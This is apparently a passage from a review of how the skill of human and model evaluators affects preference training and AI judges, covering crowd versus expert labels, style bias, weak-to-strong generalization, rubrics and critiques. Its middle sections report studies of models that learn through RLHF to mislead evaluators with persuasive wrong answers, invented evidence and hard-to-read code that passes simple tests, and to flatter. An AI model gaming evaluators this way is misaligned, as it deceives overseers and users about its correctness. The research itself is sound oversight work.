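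A low reliability score doesn't always mean that the experts are poor judges. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians' ratings of answers to emergency questions had intraclass correlations near zero, but the clinicians approved of most of the answers, so there may have been few differences in quality to agree about. Zhu's perfect judge had a mediocre reliability score for the same reason.

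### Model judges and the crowd

A model judge may agree with laypeople more often than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues also gave their 25 questions in each field to GPT-4 and to ten laypeople. The table shows how often each pair of evaluators preferred the same answer.

| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Expert and model judge | 64% | 60% |
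| Layperson and model judge | 80% | 80% |

Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field, or one question out of 25, and lowered its agreement with the laypeople by the same amount. In its explanations, the judge often repeated details from the answers and treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts looked for advice that was accurate and easy to follow.

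GPT-4 is an old model, but Jha found a smaller difference in the same direction with three newer open-weight judges. They matched the crowd's majority label 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points more often than the experts'. These differences are small compared with the judges' inconsistency. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only the format of one judge's verdicts, just 47% of them matched its earlier verdicts.

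One possible cause is that developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preference labels, but Jha had no access to the training data and could not check. If that is the cause, testing a judge against crowd labels will overestimate its accuracy.

An expert can agree with crowdworkers more often than with a language model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a domain expert labeled 120 TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the comments and a language model's label on 75.8%. The crowdworkers had a well-defined question, which may have reduced the advantage of expertise.

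Model judges can also be more lenient than experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether the AI had expressed uncertainty appropriately in 50 answers. They agreed on 74% of them. All four model judges approved more answers than the stricter clinician.

### Who counts as an expert

Companies now recruit specialists for work that general crowdworkers used to do, as Mercor does with doctors and lawyers. For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed expert workers on labeling platforms such as Surge AI and Outlier. Developers and platforms usually define an expert as someone with a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant field. According to Pota, the platforms grant this status by opaque methods and sometimes withdraw it arbitrarily. A developer who buys "expert" labels may therefore know little about how the platform chose the people who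 wrote them.

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. Szymanski and colleagues required experts to work in the relevant profession, and their dietitians had between two and 30 years of experience. Chakrabarty and colleagues relied on a degree to identify experts. Two of the four professionals in the literary translation study had published translations, one of them more than 30, but the other two specialized in academic translation. The physicians who rated answers for Afolabi and colleagues included specialists in radiology and anesthetics, and some of the questions were probably well outside their daily work.

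A screening test with known answers, like the one that predicted the accuracy of newly trained essay raters, measures competence more directly than any of these qualifications. Such a test would suit the insurance question well, because that question has one correct figure as its answer.

Pota objects that many subjects have no such answer key. In the humanities and social sciences, Pota argues, developers reduce expertise to remembering facts, although much of a scholar's work is weighing rival interpretations. A historian comparing two essays on the causes of the First World War could fail a screening test just for disagreeing with the historian who wrote the test.

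## How under-qualified evaluators go wrong

The evaluator in the accounting example could have picked the polished wrong answer for several reasons. She may not know how accrual accounting works. She may know, but have only thirty seconds for each pair. She may be paid per label and skim both answers. Or the form may have left out the payment date, so nobody could have worked out the right figure. These causes all produce the same label but need different remedies. An accountant would have the missing knowledge and might work faster. But an accountant could still skim, and couldn't calculate the expense without the date.

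### Judging by appearance

Evaluators who can't check whether an answer is right can still judge it by how long, fluent, confident and tidy it is. These features often accompany quality, but a model can learn to produce them without getting anything else right.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by models, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded.

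A further experiment suggests that crowdworkers often miss factual errors. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for authoritative outputs. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious outputs than in outputs in the models' normal style, but the crowdworkers found more. The researchers knew what they were testing and were not specialists in every topic, so their count is only an estimate of the true number.

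Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different request, and the crowdworkers rated it below the alternative more than 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. But noticing an irrelevant answer takes a few seconds, while checking a fact can take a search, so the crowdworkers may have lacked the time or incentive to check facts rather than the ability.

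A system trained on such ratings would probably learn to sound confident. Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. Llama 2 13B, trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that preference training was the cause.

Model judges don't get tired, but they can be just as superficial. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's answers and measured how far its score fell on a popular benchmark with a model judge. Reversing or changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because sarcasm affects every sentence and the false fact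 only one. Even so, acting on a wrong answer usually harms a reader more than reading a sarcastic one does.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges score each answer on style, correctness and other criteria. Across the models they tested, the overall score had a correlation of almost exactly 1 with the style score and 0.88 with the correctness score. This is weaker evidence than the altered answers, because better models may both write better and make fewer mistakes.

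A preference for style counts as an error only if the style doesn't help the reader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five model judges with two human readers on 30 pairs of answers that differed in their use of markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The readers chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it more often, and GPT-4o chose it about as often. There were only two readers, and one was the study's lead researcher.

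### Whether expertise or instructions help

Citations offer a rough test of whether experts look past appearances, because a citation looks authoritative whether or not the source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked two models with web search their own questions and chose the better answer. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Its initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. Both studies added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model. In the table, a positive number means voters tended to prefer answers with more of the feature.

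| Feature | Public voters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | −0.15 |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers penalized them. However, the researchers' figure also includes citations that contradict the claim, which had no significant effect on the public's votes.

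Expertise is a plausible explanation, but the platforms differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues removed markdown and gave every answer a standard format, so voters had less style to reward. The two groups also asked different questions, and someone who wants a restaurant recommendation has less reason to open the sources than someone with a scientific question. Votes on scientific answers don't always look so discerning, either. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar voting system in which the number of citations almost decided some votes.

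Experts can also favor longer answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the researchers' comparisons. After adjusting for how varied the sources were and how much unique content each answer had, they found that extra citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning and length made no significant difference. But in a smaller dataset, labeled by 31 annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. That dataset has only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for whichever model wrote more.

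Telling an evaluator to ignore a feature may have little effect. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction about length to the prompts of four model judges, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same, even though two of the judges strongly favored longer answers.

More detailed instructions can even make experts less accurate. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys evaluated model-written legal work on 30 tasks. For each task, different prompts to the same model produced work at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys either scored the work against a detailed rubric written by other legal experts or chose the better of two pieces. The rankings from their choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores, and choosing took less than half the time.

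The intended order is an indirect measure of legal quality, and different rubrics might have done better. But the result makes sense if a good memo depends on judgment that is hard to break down into a checklist. The biology markers without degrees did well because their mark scheme contained the answers. A checklist that gives credit for a section on risks is less help to someone who can't tell whether the analysis of those risks is sound.

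### More persuasive without being more correct

If evaluators approve whatever convinces them, training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

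The 35 reading evaluators were experienced native speakers of English, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The ten programming evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew the programming language well. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences and the other with a reward model built for the task. For programming, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate the few simple tests that people tend to write.

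| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of outputs that were actually correct. Afterward, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator tried. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test.

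The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. Lack of time is a more likely explanation, at least for reading, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. Groups of three to five people produced the answer key with no time limit, so ordinary careful readers could evidently find the right answers. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the experiment can't show how much greater skill would have helped.

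Missing information may have mattered even more during training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward model in the reading task was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage. In about 87% of cases that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

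Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; guessing would give 50%. An appendix to another version of the critique gives 36% and 70%, but the rise is large either way. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

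In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The comparison is imperfect, because someone with three minutes can still look up a quotation. The finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but the critique weakens the claim that ordinary preference training would produce such models.

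The programming result has a similar but milder problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that preference training can make answers both more popular and more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On questions from a simulated marketplace, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

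Before hiring experts, a developer who sees approval rise without a rise in correctness should therefore find out what the evaluators and the reward model could check. An expert who hasn't seen the passage can't verify a quotation from it either. Skill probably matters more for programs, since a better programmer would think of harder tests. Telling evaluators to try very large or unusual inputs might provide some of the same benefit, because those in a pilot study used only about two simple tests per program.

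### Choosing a winner without knowing

An evaluator who can't tell which answer is better should say so, but many labeling forms ask for a winner anyway. A "tie" button doesn't solve this, because it means the answers are equally good, not that the evaluator doesn't know. Three of the researchers behind *SciArena* reviewed 150 votes from the platform's users and declined to judge 17 of them because they didn't know the subject. If the form had required a choice, those 17 labels would have looked like any others.

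The effect on training depends on how evaluators choose when they don't know which answer is right. Suppose they know in 70% of pairs, and the right answer is the more polished one in half of those pairs. If they guess at random on the remaining 30%, polished answers win 50% of all comparisons, and the guesses only add random error. If they choose the more polished answer instead, polished answers win 65% of all comparisons. A reward model would then learn to reward polish, even though the evaluators didn't favor it when they knew which answer was right.

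Guesses by model judges aren't always random either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each, and score every answer separately. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of verdicts contradicted the judge's majority choice for that pair. On 21 of the 29 tasks, one judge favored whichever answer came first.

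A judge may have grounds for preferring one answer even when the scores differ only slightly. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for better answers to score higher, and a direct comparison may pick up real differences that the scores miss. Yagubyan also chose closely matched answers on purpose. But a judge that changes its verdict when nothing else has changed, or whose verdict depends on the order of the answers, gives a developer less information than a single confident label suggests.

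Pay can discourage people from admitting ignorance. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid 9 dollars for a correct verdict given with full confidence, 1 dollar for a wrong one given with full confidence, and 2 dollars for "unsure". An evaluator with probability p of being right could expect this much from a fully confident verdict:

9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

An evaluator with no idea whether a program is correct has a 50% chance of guessing right, and would earn 5 dollars on average from a confident guess but only 2 dollars for honestly answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers because they wanted a decision on each program. They caution against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. A developer who wanted evaluators to abstain when unsure could pay 3 dollars for a correct label, nothing for a wrong one and 2 dollars for "I can't tell".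 Evaluators would then earn more on average by guessing only if they had more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

Expertise reduces the number of pairs an evaluator can't judge, but experts may still not admit when they can't judge one. A doctor asked about accounting needs the option to abstain as much as anyone else. Letting evaluators abstain, and paying them fairly when they do, probably costs less than finding an expert for every subject, though the developer still needs somebody to judge the pairs they skip.

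Lack of effort requires different measures. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. An "I can't tell" button wouldn't help with users who don't know what they have missed. Test pairs with an obvious winner can identify some careless evaluators, as they did for Hosking and colleagues, but passing such a test shows only that an evaluator is paying attention.

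### Mistaken beliefs about the system

An evaluator who understands a subject perfectly can still give harmful labels if they are mistaken about the system being trained. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car steers perfectly. Evaluators who assume it does, and so prefer the cliff road, may train a less capable car to take that road and drive off the edge.

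Standard models of preference assume that evaluators judge either what happened in each example or how good each action would be if the system behaved perfectly afterwards. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, an evaluator judges an action by what she expects the system to do next. The ideal belief about what the system will do is the one that leads her to give the labels that train the best system those examples could produce, though that system may be far from perfect.

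They prove a limit on the damage in a simple case. Suppose the evaluator's estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal estimate by δ, and that training follows her labels exactly. The trained system's expected total reward then falls short of the best achievable by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to reward one step later. The mistaken belief changes the system's behavior only in that situation. Each visit to it costs at most δ, and the number of visits, with later ones counting for less, is at most 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss can't exceed 20. When the evaluator is wrong about several actions, the limit depends on her largest error.

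A simulation tested the idea on a grid where a program had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The program sometimes moved at random, and the simulated evaluator assumed some rate of random moves when choosing between routes. When the true rate was 50%, the average return was −8.45 with an evaluator who assumed no random moves and −7.36 with one who assumed the correct rate. Underestimating the program also lowered the return. When the program never moved at random, an evaluator who assumed a rate of 30% reduced the return from 7.92 to 1.71. Assuming the correct rate gave the best result at three of the four true rates tested, but when the true rate was 10%, assuming no random moves worked better.

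Dandekar and colleagues then studied whether people's beliefs affect their preferences. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others watched neither. All then compared pairs of violation-free clips, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Each group had 46 people after those who failed attention checks were excluded.

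Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so it may not describe participants' less certain choices. The researchers did not train a car on these labels, so it is unknown how much the participants' mistaken beliefs would harm its driving.

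Driving skill would not correct such a belief. An excellent driver who has never seen the car fail may overestimate it as easily as anyone else, and may be more likely to prefer maneuvers that only an excellent driver can manage. The evaluator lacks information about the system. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the system's known limitations and showing them its latest behavior as training proceeds. Here, better instructions could help more than better credentials, provided the evaluators understand what the limitations mean in practice.

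### Blind spots shared by judge and model

A model judge may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates, particularly if both learned from similar data. If both equate an expense with whatever the company paid this year, the judge will approve the evaluated model's wrong answer to the insurance question, and training will reinforce it. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the mistake, but Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven families still made many of the same errors.

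Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over equally good ones by others. Yagubyan lists it among the biases that earlier researchers found in model judges. It is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. A fair test needs an outside check on quality, such as using pairs in which the judge's own answer is known to be wrong and another model's is known to be correct. GPT-4o appeared to judge less well when it used its own wrong answers as references, which suggests one way self-preference could arise.

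The best evidence on the source of shared blind spots concerns style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the choices of four reward models and three model judges with the majority choice of three people on each pair. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

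Human labels appear to be part of the cause. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. These preferences may have been reasonable for those answers. But across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models apparently learned a general rule from a modest pattern in the labels.

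More skilled human evaluators might have produced a weaker pattern, but any feature that often accompanies good answers can mislead a reward model, even if the evaluators never cared about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead gave the reward models extra training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Someone must identify the blind spot before this remedy can be used. A judge with the same blind spot is unlikely to notice it, but a person with no special expertise may see at once that an answer is flattering.

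## When weak evaluators still supply useful preferences

A person who has never studied accounting can still tell that an answer flatters her, contradicts itself or ignores the question. Her labels therefore carry some information, and a model trained on them can become better than she is at the task she was judging. Random errors can average out, and a capable learner can pick up a rule from the cases she gets right and apply it to the cases she gets wrong. Her comparisons between bad answers can also show how to improve them, even if she couldn't write a good one. How much these effects help depends on the kind of mistakes she makes.

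### Errors the learner can't copy

Suppose an evaluator marks answers as right or wrong, and a random 30% of her marks are mistaken. As with the automated essay scorers, the learner can't predict these mistakes, so with enough marks it can be right nearly every time.

Now suppose she misjudges the longest 30% of answers and no others. A learner can match all her marks by reversing the correct verdict on those answers, but it will then be right only 70% of the time.

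Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the effects of random and systematic label errors using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. When the weak classifier used a subset of the strong one's features, the strong one could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and it improved little on the weak classifier's labels. The strong classifier did much better than its labels when the researchers instead made them by flipping correct labels at random until they were no more accurate than the weak classifier's. The researchers also added random flips to a weak classifier's labels. Training removed these random errors but kept the systematic ones, so the strong classifier recovered only to about the weak one's level.

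### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

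(trained on weak labels − weak model) / (trained on correct labels − weak model)

In an image-recognition test, the weak model scored 56.6%. A stronger model scored 64.2% when trained on the weak model's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so with weak labels it closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. The strongest student recovered about 25% of it when trained by the weakest supervisor. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless.

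The results were worst for preferences. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on the kind of comparisons that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point raised the share recovered by about five percentage points, but finding that point required correct labels. The researchers also did not optimize a language model against the reward model, which could have magnified the remaining errors.

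These models are old, but two caveats in the paper still apply. The students had been trained on a lot of human writing about the tasks, so they may have needed only a hint about what to do. The larger students were also surprisingly bad at copying the small model's mistakes. A future model may be much better at copying people's mistakes, since its training data will contain so many of them.

A student can also gain because its knowledge differs from its supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines this complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. So we can't tell how useful an evaluator's labels will be from her accuracy alone.

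Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for the error of a simplified student that learns from a supervisor's labels and can represent only some patterns. The student's squared error is the error it would have with perfect labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Suppose the supervisor's squared error of 5 splits into parts of 4 and 1, and the student's error with perfect labels would be 2. The student's error is 3, lower than its supervisor's, if it can represent only the smaller part, and 6 if it can represent only the larger part. These totals match those in one of Li and Cai's examples. They also show that a developer may be unable to tell which case applies even with unlimited unlabeled data, but can tell with a modest number of correct labels.

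Other theoretical work shows that the gain is limited. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study reward models that already contain roughly the right knowledge and need weak labels to bring it out. They prove that weak labels can do this, but that the weak model's own error limits the accuracy the reward model can reach. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that a gap between weakly supervised students and those trained on correct labels has persisted across several studies.

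The student may also meet different cases from those its supervisor learned on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In their model, a student with enough weak labels outperforms its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the photos each learned from. If they aren't, the student can fail to outperform its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that in such conditions the student often performed worse than its supervisors. Preference training can itself create this mismatch, because it changes the answers evaluators have to judge.

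### Preference labels from a very small model

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) reports the most favorable results for weak preference labels. Tao and Li trained a 125-million-parameter language model on part of a public dataset of human preferences and had it label the rest. They trained models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on either its labels or the original human labels. The small model matched the human label on 60.6% of pairs, yet the models trained on its labels had gold rewards about as high as, or higher than, those of the models trained on human labels. Larger labelers, including GPT-4, did no better.

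The small model's preferences were useful partly because its mistakes fell mostly on close calls. When it agreed with people, the preferred answer's gold reward was 2.27 points higher than the other's on average. When it disagreed, its choice scored only 0.36 points lower on average, and the gold reward favored its choice 44% of the time. The human labels were evidently noisy too, so matching them is a modest achievement. The small model had also learned from human labels, so it had no obvious way to correct a misconception that the human evaluators shared.

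In Tao and Li's most surprising result, a model trained using only the labels that contradicted the human ones still rose in gold reward from about 2.2 to 4.0, compared with 4.8 for the full set. This doesn't show that the reversed preferences were useful, because the procedure first trains a model to imitate the preferred answers and only then uses the comparisons. Imitating either answer in each pair would probably have made an untuned model more helpful.

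### Two weak answers and the difference between them

In the insurance example, suppose both answers are wrong. One records an expense of 12,000 dollars, and the other records 4,000 because it counts four months instead of three. An evaluator who knows the cost should be spread over the year, but also miscounts the months, will prefer 4,000. Her label is right even though she couldn't have given the correct figure.

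Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied how much a model can learn from such differences. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In their simplest experiment, the starting model wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number to 4.4, while training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the number to 81.1. Training the starting model on the reverse preference lowered the number to 1.1, and training it on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it.

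The model went far beyond anything in its training data, and by the end it was turning nearly every word into a heading. This happened because the pairs showed which direction to move in but not where to stop. Learning from such pairs can let a model overtake its evaluator, but it can also make the model overshoot.

In a more practical test, Geng and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They generated pairs of answers with two smaller models, which averaged 57.5 and 45.8, and always marked the answer from the larger of the two as better. Training on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 63.4. Training instead on a standard dataset, in which much larger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them, raised it to 63.0. Even when the preferred answers came from the model that averaged 45.8 and the rejected ones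 from a still weaker model, training raised the average to 59.3.

The researchers labeled the larger model's answers as better without having an evaluator read them, because they knew that model was usually better. When they checked the labels with GPT-4o, it agreed with 80.5% of them. The experiment therefore shows that weak *answers* can be useful when most pairs are labeled correctly. In a related test on another model, correct labels raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversed labels lowered it to 63.2. But two datasets that correctly ranked very strong answers above slightly weaker ones made the 8-billion-parameter model worse, perhaps because training made both kinds of answer less likely.

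Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. They represent the truth, the student and the two models that supply the pairs as directions in a space with many dimensions. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the truth. It follows from accuracy by the same formula as the correlation c in the section on optimization, so accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% give cosines of 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Training moves the student toward the better supplier's direction and away from the worse one's. The first steps help if

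(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

The overlap is large when the difference between the suppliers' errors points the same way as the student's error. For an 80% accurate student and suppliers at 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.096. If the suppliers' errors are unrelated, training makes the student worse once the cosine between the difference in their errors and the student's error exceeds about 0.16.

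Errors in random directions rarely line up that well when there are many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen suppliers at these accuracies would help. But real models and people don't make random errors, because many of them learned from the same sources. If both answers in a pair contain a misconception to the same degree, it cancels out, and the student neither learns nor unlearns it. A misconception is dangerous when it appears more often in the preferred answers and the student already leans toward it.

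A known difference between two models can also help test evaluators. Cai and Li propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, an attentive user should choose it about 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random about 50%. The developer has to estimate the 70% separately, and Cai and Li suggest using a few tens of labels from engineers or language experts. A user who chooses the stronger model just because its prose is smoother would still pass the test.

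### Rubrics

Developers can also help evaluators make better judgments. A rubric, like a reference answer, lets many evaluators use an expert's knowledge, but they still have to tell whether an answer meets each requirement.

In *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics with model judges on Greek bar exam questions. The researchers gave every judge a correct answer and, in one condition, also showed which passages legal experts had highlighted as essential. They compared the judges with two lawyers, who had scored five AI systems' answers to 87 questions. They measured agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a judge and the lawyers are equally confident about which system is better in every pair.

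The highlighted passages raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.723 to 0.856, level with the larger GPT-4.1. Five of the seven judges improved, but Gemma-3-27B fell from 0.819 to 0.749 and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest OpenAI model, from 0.542 to 0.372. Five systems give only ten pairs to compare, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The weakest judge may also have been unable to recognize a highlighted point when an answer put it in different words.

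Rubrics introduce their own errors. If an expert leaves a valid argument out of a rubric, evaluators will consistently mark down work that uses it, and their agreement will look like competence. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* ranked legal work much less accurately with a detailed rubric than when they chose between two pieces, so even experts can judge less accurately when they follow a rubric.

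### Critiques and smaller questions

A model-written critique points out possible faults in an answer. It helps most when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm, as with the composite number 30,031 in the faulty proof about primes. The evaluator must still be able to check the objection, because the fault may not exist.

Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, and the evaluator believes every objection. If half the answers are wrong, 80% of the objections are justified. If the system improves until only 10% of its answers are wrong, 31% of the objections are justified. The evaluator would then be right 80% of the time by following the critic and 90% of the time by approving everything. A critic that was useful early in training can therefore become harmful later, even though its error rates haven't changed.

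One way to help a weak evaluator is to have a second model argue against the first. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) cites experiments in which a deliberately handicapped judge reached better verdicts when the debating models were more persuasive. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved more wrong answers after training had made a single model more persuasive. The difference may be that a debate opponent can point out the weak step in an argument, though the judge still has to recognize which side has found a real fault.

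Another approach is to split a judgment into questions that an evaluator can answer. For the insurance premium, the questions might be how many months the policy covers, how many of those months fall before 31 December, and what that share of 12,000 dollars is. Someone who knows no accounting could check all three answers. But whoever wrote the questions had to apply the accounting rule, so expertise is still needed to divide up the task. If that person shared the misconception about prepayments, they would ask only how much the company paid this year, and every evaluator would confirm the wrong figure.

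Splitting a task into steps also gives an evaluator more chances to reject a sound answer by mistake. If she wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and her mistakes are independent, she will reject about 18% of sound ten-step answers.

### Sending hard cases to experts

A cheap evaluator may be able to judge most comparisons in a large dataset, which would let a developer save expert time for the hard ones. A person or a program would first have to identify which comparisons are hard.

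Mallen and Belrose tried using the learner's own uncertainty to choose which examples to label accurately. They trained a model on cheap labels, then bought accurate labels for the examples on which its predictions were closest to 50%. At one intermediate budget this gave 79% accuracy, compared with 77% when they chose the examples at random, but the margins of error overlap. At higher budgets it made no clear difference. If the cheap evaluators share a misconception, the learner's predictions on the affected examples will be confident but wrong, so the method will never send those examples to an expert.

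Testing a reward model against verified labels can reveal its confident errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people label a set of comparisons under a strict protocol and tested their reward model on it. For each comparison the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified ones. For each one it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, with four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Strong language models then labeled the retrieved comparisons, using similar human-labeled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the reward model helped filter tens of millions more comparisons without human checks.

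One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The researchers report that the human labels and their use in guiding the models both contributed. The human labelers had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models, but they remained responsible for the verdict. This method can find only the kinds of error that the verified set contains. If no comparison in that set involves prepayments, a misconception about prepayments will survive all eight rounds.

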